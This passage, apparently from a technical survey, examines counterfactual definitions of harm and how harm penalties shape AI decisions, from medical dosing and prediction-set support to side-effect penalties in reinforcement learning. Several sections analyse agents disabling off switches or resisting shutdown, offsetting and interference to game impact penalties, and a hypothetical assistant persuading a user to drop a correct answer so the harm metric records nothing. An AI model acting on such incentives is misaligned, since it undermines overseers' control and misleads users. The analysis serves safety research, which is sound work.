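Beckers and colleagues' first criticism of default actions is that performing the default can never count as harmful. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare and terrible reaction has clearly harmed the patient, yet following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that choosing it does not imply the action is right or harmless. The same prescription can count as harmful when compared with no treatment. This answers the objection to the formula, but it also means that a hospital that adopts its guidelines as the default cannot expect the formula to detect every harm.

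Another criticism of using no treatment as the default is that a system would then prefer treating nobody, which has zero harm, to giving treatment 2. This is true of a system that only minimizes harm, but a system that maximized Richens and colleagues' harm-penalized utility would do so only if the weight on harm were above 3, because treatment 2's gain in survival is three times its harm. Richens and colleagues also defend the comparison with no treatment as normal medical usage. When one drug would have helped a patient more than another, doctors usually call the weaker drug less effective, not harmful.

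Beckers and colleagues also object that a modeler can tailor the result by choosing the paths, and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues answer that analysts who study path-specific effects choose their paths too, and that a single formula for every case gives worse answers. In their main example, a soldier is drowning and his officer can swim out to rescue him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

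The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But under AC2, we can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue attempt would then have kept the second sharpshooter from firing too, and the soldier would have lived. The officer therefore harmed him, and the harm is strict because a rescue attempt would not have turned out worse. Richens and colleagues find this verdict plainly wrong. Both the direct and the total harm are zero.

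Yet when we hold the first sharpshooter fixed, we ignore the fact that he would have fired if the officer had moved. We got the right answer about the second thief in the same way, by ignoring the fact that Eve would have acted if Alice had not. This seems legitimate for a thief but not for an officer who stayed where he was, perhaps because the thief took something while the officer only failed to save someone. Halpern's theory doesn't make this distinction. Richens and colleagues can make it, but only by choosing the paths for each case.

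A different example shows a weakness in the default utility itself. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his welfare after the robbery. But then Alice's decision also satisfies H1 and H2, so she counts as having harmed Bob by not giving him a present. This happens because a default utility is set for the person affected and stays the same whoever acts. Default actions avoid the problem by letting the analyst expect different things of Alice and Eve.

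The third objection is about a theft that someone else reimburses. Bob has $1. Alice steals $K$ dollars from him through his credit card, and Eve then gives him $K$ dollars, so he ends up with the $1 he started with. If that is his default, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. The full $K$ dollars count as harm only if Bob's default is at least $1 + K$, so the default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole. Richens and colleagues' total harm is also zero here, but they can hold Eve's gift fixed and obtain a direct harm of $K$. Beckers and colleagues could perhaps assess Bob's welfare before Eve's gift arrives, but the modeler would then also have to choose when to measure it. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* repeats the criticisms of default actions but does not discuss the soldier or the reimbursed theft.

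The two sides also disagree about whether harm can be computed in practice. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general. The running time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, but they expect most practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even a simple model for choosing a drug dose has infinitely many possible doses and outcomes.

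Philosophers disagree about how much such counterexamples matter. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) gives only limited weight to objections that the accounts get certain special cases wrong. If that is right, the counterexamples are less of a problem for a rule meant for ordinary decisions. But the autonomous car case has the same causal structure as the theft and the shooting, and designers have to plan for situations like it.

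### Who chooses the default?

Richens and colleagues describe the need to choose a default as "a feature rather than a fault", and Beckers and colleagues also call the flexibility of their default utility a feature. Norcross has defended a similar view of harm since *Harming In Context* (2005). According to his chapter *Contextualism*, saying that an act harms someone means that it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have. Which alternative is "appropriate" depends on the conversation, just as the place meant by "here" does.

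It is hard to say how a conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, would therefore avoid claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one. We would say only that an act left someone worse off than one alternative and perhaps better off than another. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that their positions are quite close. Thieme, by contrast, argues in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* that each situation raises questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the available acts are relevant to those questions.

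An automated system has no conversation from which to infer the default, so someone has to specify it in advance. Making the default explicit lets other people inspect it and object. In the case of the missed tumor, the family and the hospital can see that they disagree about the default rather than about medicine. But this brings them no closer to agreement, and in the autonomous car case, Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is not meant to resolve the conflict. They also note that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act mentions harm more than 25 times. If a law banned harmful decisions and adopted either definition without fixing the default, the company that built the system could choose a default that made its own decisions look harmless.

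Reporting the harm under several defaults would make this harder. Some conclusions hold under every default. In the table of treatments, for example, treatment 1 is never more harmful than doing nothing, because no patient does worse with it than without it. But the choice between treatments 1 and 2 depends on the default, even though the definition of harm was supposed to settle it.

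## What does an AI system do when it is penalized for counterfactual harm?

An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2. Richens and colleagues give it one by subtracting harm from utility. Their harm-penalized utility is

$$v(x, l, y; M) = u(x, l, y) - \lambda\, h(x, l, y; M),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. Expected utility equals the default's expected utility plus expected benefit minus expected harm, so the expected value of $v$ is

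$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid x, l; M] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \bar{x}, l] + \mathbb{E}[b \mid x, l; M] - (1 + \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}[h \mid x, l; M].$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least $1 + \lambda$ more units of expected benefit. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility, and with a negative $\lambda$ it would seek out harm. With $\lambda = 1$ and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5. The two treatments tie when $\lambda = 0$, and any positive $\lambda$ favors treatment 1.

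A designer could instead set a hard limit, so that the agent maximizes expected utility among the actions whose expected harm is at most some number $\alpha$. The default action always meets the limit because its harm is zero. A limit of 0.05 rules out treatment 2 even when the only alternative is no treatment, although treatment 2 saves four times as many patients as it harms. A limit of 0.1 allows treatment 2 and leaves it tied with treatment 1, because harm within the limit is not penalized. Under a penalty, the agent always prefers the less harmful of two equally good actions, but enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm.

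### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues compare a harm penalty with a more familiar kind of caution. In their example, Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number $K$ from 0 to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone ($K = 1$).

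| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

Multiplying the investment harms Alice when it loses money, because she then loses $K$ times as much. Her expected loss on the original investment, counting gains as zero, is $8.33, so the expected harm is $8.33(K - 1)$ dollars when $K$ is at least 1. Cancelling harms her whenever she would have made more than $80. (A sign error in Richens and colleagues' appendix gives a lower figure for cancelling, but it doesn't affect what any of the agents choose.)

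An agent that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

Portfolio theory deals with this by penalizing variance. Let the agent maximize the expected return minus $\beta$ times the variance. The scores are then

$$\text{multiply: } 100K - 10{,}000\,\beta K^2, \qquad \text{add \$10: } 110 - 10{,}000\,\beta, \qquad \text{cancel: } 80.$$

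The best multiple is $K = 1/(200\beta)$, capped at 20, and below the cap it scores $1/(4\beta)$. Multiplying beats the extra $10 when $\beta$ is below about 0.0032, and cancelling beats it when $\beta$ is above 0.003. These ranges overlap, so the agent never takes the extra $10. Cancelling overtakes multiplying when $1/(4\beta) = 80$, at $\beta = 0.003125$. At that point the agent switches from multiplying Alice's investment by 1.6 to cancelling it.

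This is odd because the extra $10 makes Alice better off whatever the market does. The agent turns it down because her return would still have a variance of 10,000. The market would cause that variance even without the trade, but the penalty counts it against the trade.

The harm-averse agent gives a multiple $K$ of 1 or more a score of $100K - 8.33\lambda(K - 1)$. The score is linear in $K$, so the best multiple is always either 1 or 20. If $\lambda$ is below about 11.9, the agent multiplies by 20, and otherwise it takes the extra $10. It never cancels the trade, because cancelling has a lower expected return and causes more harm than making the trade.

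The comparison with the default matters more here than the focus on losses. Suppose we penalize the variance of the *difference* between Alice's return and the return she would have had under the default. The trade changes her return by exactly $10, so this variance is zero, and an agent with a high enough $\beta$ would make the trade. But this penalty is also counterfactual, because it compares two returns that Alice could never both receive.

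A harm-averse agent can still be reckless. With $\lambda = 10$ it requires $11 of benefit for every $1 of harm, yet it still multiplies the investment by 20, which gives Alice a 16% chance of losing 20 times what she would have lost. It does this because each extra multiple brings about $108 of expected benefit for $8.33 of expected harm, a ratio of 13 to 1. A hard limit of $10 on expected harm would stop the agent at $K = 2.2$, with an expected return of $220. Someone who wanted a moderately cautious assistant would find this limit easier to set than $\lambda$, because no value of $\lambda$ leads the agent to choose a multiple between 1 and 20.

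### Does every factual objective fail?

Alice could also get the result she wants from a factual objective that gives the trade a bonus. Richens and colleagues argue that fixes like this stop working when the environment changes. They consider only changes to how actions lead to outcomes, through a new causal mechanism or a new distribution of background factors. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2, for example, is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximizes it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

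- **Theorem 2.** With any positive $\lambda$, expected harm-penalized utility is not strictly harmful in any environment.
- **Theorem 3.** There is a change after which maximizing the person's expected utility is strictly harmful, provided that their utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action.
- **Theorem 4.** For every factual objective, there is a change after which maximizing it is strictly harmful, provided that the person's utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions.

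Utility is outcome dependent for a set of actions if each action's best outcome is better than every other action's worst outcome. This is a weak condition, and in the medical example it fails only for someone who would rather die under one option than survive under another.

Theorem 2 follows from the definitions. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher harm-penalized utility, so the agent would have chosen it.

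Theorem 4 relies on environments that have the same outcome statistics. Suppose an agent must choose between treatment 2 and a third treatment that also has an 80% survival rate and has an expected harm of 0.1. The harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 if all the allergic patients would have recovered untreated, and 0 if none would. Survival rates are the same in both cases, so a factual objective must rank the two treatments the same way in both. If it ranks treatment 2 higher, it is strictly harmful in the first case, and if it ranks treatment 3 higher, it is strictly harmful in the second. If it ranks them equally, it is strictly harmful in both, because a policy that maximizes it may choose either treatment.

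This is a problem for training on human feedback. Doctors could teach an agent to avoid treatment 2 by rating deaths after it as worse than deaths after treatment 3. But if treatment 2 later became the safer of the two, the ratings would be wrong, and no one could tell from survival data.

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. The theorems show only that such a change exists, not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. In Theorem 3, an action that maximizes expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility, and a real agent would rarely face such a tie.

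Theorem 4 also has an exception. An objective that gives 1 point for taking the default action and 0 for anything else is factual, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default causes zero harm and no action can cause less. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent to two options, neither of which is simply the default. Nobody would want an agent that always takes the default, since it would forgo every possible benefit, but the theorem is false as worded unless we restrict the options in the same way.

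A more serious problem is that Theorem 2 assumes the harm-penalized agent knows the causal model of the new environment, while the factual agents get only outcome data, though in unlimited amounts. The harm-penalized agent could not learn from outcome data whether the harm of treatment 2 was 0 or 0.2. If it still believed the harm was 0.1, it would be indifferent between treatments 2 and 3 and might choose the more harmful one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the model is often unknown and suggest using an upper bound on harm instead. But the bound that follows from survival rates alone is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so the two are tied again.

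The theorems show that a fixed way of scoring outcomes cannot replace knowledge of the mechanism that produces them, but they don't show that an agent penalized for harm could acquire that knowledge.

### The aripiprazole calculation

Exact ties may be rare, but there could be many near ties, where a slightly better outcome comes with much more harm. Richens and colleagues look for one in the dosing of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a model from a published meta-analysis of randomized trials in patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. For a daily dose of $x$ milligrams, the improvement in a patient's symptoms is

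$$y = \theta_1 x + \theta_2 f(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, $\theta_1$ has mean 0.937 and variance 0.03, $\theta_2$ has mean $-1.156$ and variance 0.10, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. On average the benefit rises with the dose, levels off and then falls. Because $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary, a few patients do worse on the drug than they would without it. Utility is the improvement $y$, and the default is a dose of zero.

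The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg, but an agent with $\lambda = 100$ would choose 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also find that lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%, and that lowering it further can cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%. The 90% cut requires a dose of a little over 16 mg, which is lower than the agent with $\lambda = 100$ would choose.

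These are calculations from a fitted model, not results from a trial that compared the doses. The percentages also don't show how small the harm is. With the parameters in the paper's appendix, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, while the average improvement is about 10.4 points. The scale runs from 30 to 210 in whole points, so a doctor would not notice a harm this small. Because the expected harm is so small, it takes a weight as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. Side effects might well justify a lower dose, but the utility function doesn't include them, so "harm" here means only that symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug.

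The calculation also assumes that a patient's noise term $\varepsilon$ is the same at every dose, so the term cancels when we compare the same patient on and off the drug. A trial that gives each patient only one dose cannot test this assumption. If the noise differed between doses, the expected harm would be larger.

Richens and colleagues use the same model to show how a factual objective can fail. In the original model, the variance rises with the dose, so a variance-averse agent chooses a lower dose and appears safe. They then add a term $\eta(10 - 0.5x)$, where $\eta$ has a standard normal distribution. Outcomes now vary a great deal among untreated patients, and the added variation shrinks as the dose rises. They report that the variance-averse agent then chooses a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the greatest average effect.

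Whether this is true depends on how the noise terms combine. If $\eta$ is a separate trait of each patient, as the equation implies, the expected harm is about 0.6 points at 17 mg and 0.9 points at 19.3 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. The paper's conclusion holds if a single trait produces all the variation that depends on the dose, as in its general formula for harm. The expected harm is then about 0.14 points at 17 mg and 0.10 points at 19.3 mg. Both versions give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose. The proof of Theorem 4 uses this same ambiguity against factual objectives, and here it determines whether the variance-averse agent is harmful at all.

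### Limiting harm in decision support

In some settings we can limit harm without a full causal model. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help people classify things such as blurry photographs. A classifier makes a shortlist of likely labels, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it. This can improve accuracy on average, but someone who would have recognized the object unaided will get it wrong if the correct label isn't on the list. The default is that people decide alone, and harm is the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

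A threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 controls the length of the list. At $t = 0$ the list contains only the classifier's top choice, and at $t = 1$ it contains every label, so people effectively decide alone. The designer sets a hard limit $\alpha$ on the average harm and looks for thresholds that keep the harm below it.

Richens and colleagues' formula would compare what a person did with the system to what they would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from what a person did alone and estimating what they would have done with the system. Both approaches give the same average because they count the same cases, but Straitouri and colleagues' approach lets a designer estimate the harm before deploying the system, using only records of unaided decisions.

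These records don't show how the same people would have done with a shortlist, so the method assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that removing wrong labels never turns a person's correct answer into an incorrect one. Under this assumption, the system harms someone exactly when they would have been right alone and the shortlist leaves out the correct label. These cases are easy to count. But nobody can verify the assumption, because that would require the same person's answers to the same question both with and without the shortlist. It would be false for someone who picks the right label from a full list but picks the wrong one when a shortlist leaves only the right label and a similar alternative.

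Interventional monotonicity requires only that the success rate doesn't fall when wrong labels are removed. An experiment can test this assumption, but the assumption gives only bounds on the harm. The lower bound is the share of cases in which the person was right without the list and the list omits the correct label. These people have to choose from the list, so they are certain to be wrong, and the bound needs no assumption. The upper bound adds the cases in which the person was wrong without the list and the list includes the correct label. This bound holds because, under interventional monotonicity, a list that includes the correct label misleads no more people than it helps, and it can help only people who would have been wrong without it.

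The upper bound can be too high to be useful. In one experiment, simulated experts working alone were right 77.1% of the time. A system whose list almost always included the correct label would have an upper bound close to 0.23, even if it rarely caused harm. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the bounds is often large.

To choose a threshold, they use conformal risk control, a method that adds a small safety margin to the harm measured on past cases. If $k$ of $n$ past cases count as harmful under counterfactual monotonicity, the threshold is acceptable when

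$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

For example, with 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, at most four of the past cases can be harmful. The average harm in new cases is then at most $\alpha$, provided the new cases come from the same distribution as the past ones.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 32,431 unaided judgments by 145 people and 194,407 judgments by 2,751 people who used shortlists. All the images were distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. The researchers chose thresholds using 10% of the images, measured the results on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The chosen thresholds usually kept harm within limits of 1% and 5%, though they were often stricter than necessary. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm, and a 1% limit ruled out the most accurate systems. The main experiments assume counterfactual monotonicity both to control harm and to measure it,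 so they cannot detect harm to people who would have been misled by a list that included the correct label. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a low average could hide much higher rates of harm in some groups.

A more recent design avoids the unobserved counterfactual by asking the person first. In the framework of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, an expert proposes a set $H$ of possible answers, and an AI system removes some and adds others to produce a final set $C$. If $Y$ is the correct answer, the requirements are

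$$P(Y \notin C \mid Y \in H) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P(Y \in C \mid Y \notin H) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The first constraint limits counterfactual harm, which here means removing a correct answer the expert had proposed. The second constraint requires the system to find most of the correct answers the expert missed. Among the sets that satisfy both, the system aims for the smallest on average. The optimal rule keeps an answer if its estimated probability is high enough, with separate cutoffs for answers the expert did and did not propose.

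Both $H$ and $C$ are on record for every case, so once the correct answer is known, anyone can count the harm without a causal model. Noorani and colleagues report that the final sets outperformed both the experts and the AI alone in image classification, numerical prediction and text-based medical decisions. But they expect experts to adapt to the system. A doctor who knows that the AI will shorten the list may propose more diagnoses than she would alone. Her proposal is then no longer good evidence of what she would have done without the AI, and the measured harm diverges from the counterfactual harm.

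The problem is greater in a conversation, where everything the person proposes after the first round may reflect what the AI told them. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide which of the person's correct answers the system must protect. The user can choose any correct answer the person proposes in the current round, one they have kept for two rounds in a row, or one they have proposed at any point. The system adjusts its cutoffs after each problem to keep the rate of violations below the user's limit. It stayed within the limits in a medical diagnosis task with simulated users and a picture-reasoning task with real ones, and changing the limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways.

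The limits apply to the AI's sets of answers but not to its messages. Suppose a person proposes the correct diagnosis, and the AI keeps it in its set but argues against it until the person drops it. If the rule protects only answers from the current round, the AI may then drop the diagnosis too, and the system records no harm.

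## Which default suits an agent that acts over many steps?

A doctor choosing one treatment can compare it with a single default, such as no treatment. The comparison is harder for a robot or software agent that may act hundreds of times. The world changes on its own during that time, so the agent may not have caused a given difference from the starting state. The agent's earlier actions also change what would happen if it then did nothing. For example, a surgeon can often safely decline to start an operation but can't safely stop halfway through.

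Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward, met this problem when they tried to prevent side effects. A side effect is damage that the reward doesn't mention, such as a vase that a robot breaks while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

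$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\ s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the default state, $d$ measures how far the world is from that default, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the robot walks around the vase because the shortcut would gain it little reward, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The formula resembles the harm-penalized utility, except that $d$ measures change in the world instead of a loss to a person.

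### Three defaults and how each fails

Suppose a task lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 1 point at every step where some object is intact in one of the two worlds and gone in the other.

The simplest default is the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere in the restaurant. The sushi existed at the start, so if the customer eats it at step 4, the agent loses a point at every step from 4 to 20, or 17 points in all. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

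The inaction default is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this default can reward the agent for rescuing something and then destroying it, which is known as offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off and break at step 4, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. If the agent takes the vase off at step 1 and leaves it alone, it loses one point for each step at which the vase is intact but would otherwise have been broken. It loses 17 points in total and finishes with 33. If it puts the vase back at step 2 and the vase breaks at step 6, the two worlds differ only at steps 4 and 5, so the agent finishes with 48.

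*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction default to prevent this. The default is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise default can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent takes a vase from a table and puts it on the belt at step 1, and the vase breaks at step 4. The vase is intact at step 1 whether or not the agent moves it, and it breaks at step 4 whether or not the agent acts at that step, so the agent loses no points for breaking it.

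The remedy is to simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the two futures. (These simulations are called inaction rollouts.) The agent now receives a penalty at step 1 for putting the vase on the belt, because the vase will break in only one of the futures.

| Default | Customer eats the sushi | Agent rescues a vase | Agent puts a safe vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
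| Starting state | Penalty at every later step | No penalty | Penalty at every step after it breaks |
| Inaction | No penalty | Penalty at every step after it would have broken | Penalty at every step after it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No penalty | One penalty, at the rescue | One penalty, when the agent moves it |

Rollouts work badly where doing nothing is dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash in both futures. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but it applies only to driving, and every other task would need its own equivalent.

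### Counting lost options

Counting broken objects requires a list of the objects that matter. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by counting the states of the world that the agent can no longer bring about. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In a world without chance, it equals $\gamma_r^N$ if the agent needs at least $N$ steps to get there, where $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and it equals 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the default state $s'$:

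$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} \max\{0,\ R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. The maximum with zero works as it does in counterfactual harm, so newly reachable states don't make up for lost ones.

Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. Pushing a box into a corner makes six of them permanently unreachable, while pushing it aside makes only one unreachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the default state. If neither push allows that, both get the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the corner.

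Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted. The auxiliary functions can be random. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers meant to give it. In one environment, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

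Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining options as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues want this so that the penalty deters the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can achieve more than it otherwise would, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. It could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The agents that used the penalties below planned with perfect models of their worlds.

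| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise default with rollouts | None |
| The same, with the starting state as default | Off switch, pallet |
| The same, with the inaction default | Vase |
| The same, penalizing only losses | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, with the inaction default | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

A version that learned without a model also failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead. The agent could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to change little. Turner and colleagues put the resulting penalty at 1, whereas comparing with shutdown would have given 250 at their discount rate.

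Krakovna and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty with a bad default can be worse than no penalty. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the rescued-vase world. Relative reachability with the starting state as default scored 0 in the sushi world, and its discounted version with the inaction default scored 0 in the vase world. With the stepwise default and rollouts, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in these two worlds and in a third with a box.

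These results are proofs of concept from 2018 and 2019. For each penalty and each world, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ that gave the best score on a measure hidden from the agent. This showed that a good weight existed, but a designer who couldn't already measure side effects might not find it. Their implementation also assumed a world without chance, in which an agent with a perfect model can compute what would have happened. In a world with chance, the agent would also need to know whether chance events would have turned out the same way if it had done nothing, as in the example of the hidden coin.

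Even a perfectly computed penalty would not measure how well off anyone is, because both methods count what the *agent* could still do. A robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key loses almost no options, but the person inside loses a great deal. Painting a house the color its owner asked for may be irreversible but harm nobody. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that such penalties assume people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so large changes tend to be bad. They add that an impact can also be neutral or good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise treats the default in this research as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well an agent performs.

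### What later work changed

Lindner and colleagues discuss a case in which offsetting is desirable. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise default with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Attainable utility preservation might even penalize it again, because closing the door changes the future compared with leaving it open. The inaction default gives the right incentive here, but the wrong one for the rescued vase. None of the three defaults includes what Lindner and colleagues think is the difference between the cases: opening the door was only a means to the task, while saving the vase was its purpose.

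One proposal was to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, so that it has a reason to leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This method gives the agent no incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, but the paper leaves worlds with chance to later work.

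More recent research has kept the old defaults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews all three and again chooses stepwise inaction, although it tries to penalize only changes for the worse. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks attainable utility preservation fourth of five goals for an agent that should accept correction and shutdown. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth rank above it, and the task ranks below. Nayebi also extends the penalty to cases where the agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, by using the agent's beliefs about that state.

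In the single-step version, Nayebi's default is an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is. This is simple to define, but in a world that changes on its own, it would bring back the sushi problem by penalizing the agent for changes it didn't cause.

Some researchers have narrowed the question for software agents built on language models to particular records and transactions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an action with doing nothing, or with another default named in a contract, and considers only listed parts of the world, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for one of these and the agent can't quickly and cheaply reverse the change by itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether their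 effects can be undone, from reading a file, which changes nothing, to actions that nobody can reverse at an acceptable cost. These tests are much easier to apply than relative reachability, but they don't measure harm, since an email can't be unsent whether it contains good news or someone's medical records.

### Harm to the same person at each step

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the outcomes of individual people. In their opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

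Their definition concerns pairs of actions in which $a$ does better than $a'$ on average. If $X_t$ is the patient's recorded state at step $t$ and $Y_t(a)$ is the potential outcome under action $a$, the harm rate is

$$HR(x; a, a') = P\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t = x\big).$$

This is the share of people who do worse under the action with the better average outcome. If a policy chooses the action with the worse average, no one counts as harmed under the definition, and people's losses appear only in the average outcome. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues instead order the actions by severity or cost, which may not give the same pairs.

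The agent maximizes the discounted sum over time of $Y_t(a) - \beta\, HR(X_t; a, a')$. Li and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to maximizing the discounted outcome while keeping the discounted sum of harm rates below a limit $\delta$. The harm rate counts how many people lose but does not measure how much they lose, so a variant of the method penalizes the expected size of the loss.

The definition compares two outcomes at the same time step, both starting from the same state, so this is a stepwise default without rollouts. Suppose a new drug gives a patient 5 points of health this month, but afterwards either drug will give her only 1 point a month. The reference drug would have given her 4 points every month. The harm is zero in the first month, because 5 is more than 4, and zero afterwards, because both drugs now give 1. As with the vase on the belt, the agent escapes the harm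 penalty for a delayed effect. The agent still takes the later losses into account because they lower the average outcome, but it gives them no extra weight as harm. Li and colleagues also allow the reference action to follow an existing policy, but that policy too starts from the state the agent has brought about.

Estimating the harm rate requires two assumptions. One is that the recorded state includes every common cause of the treatment and what follows it. The other specifies how a patient's two potential outcomes go together, using a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With normally distributed outcomes and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

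$$HR(x; a, a') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a \sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

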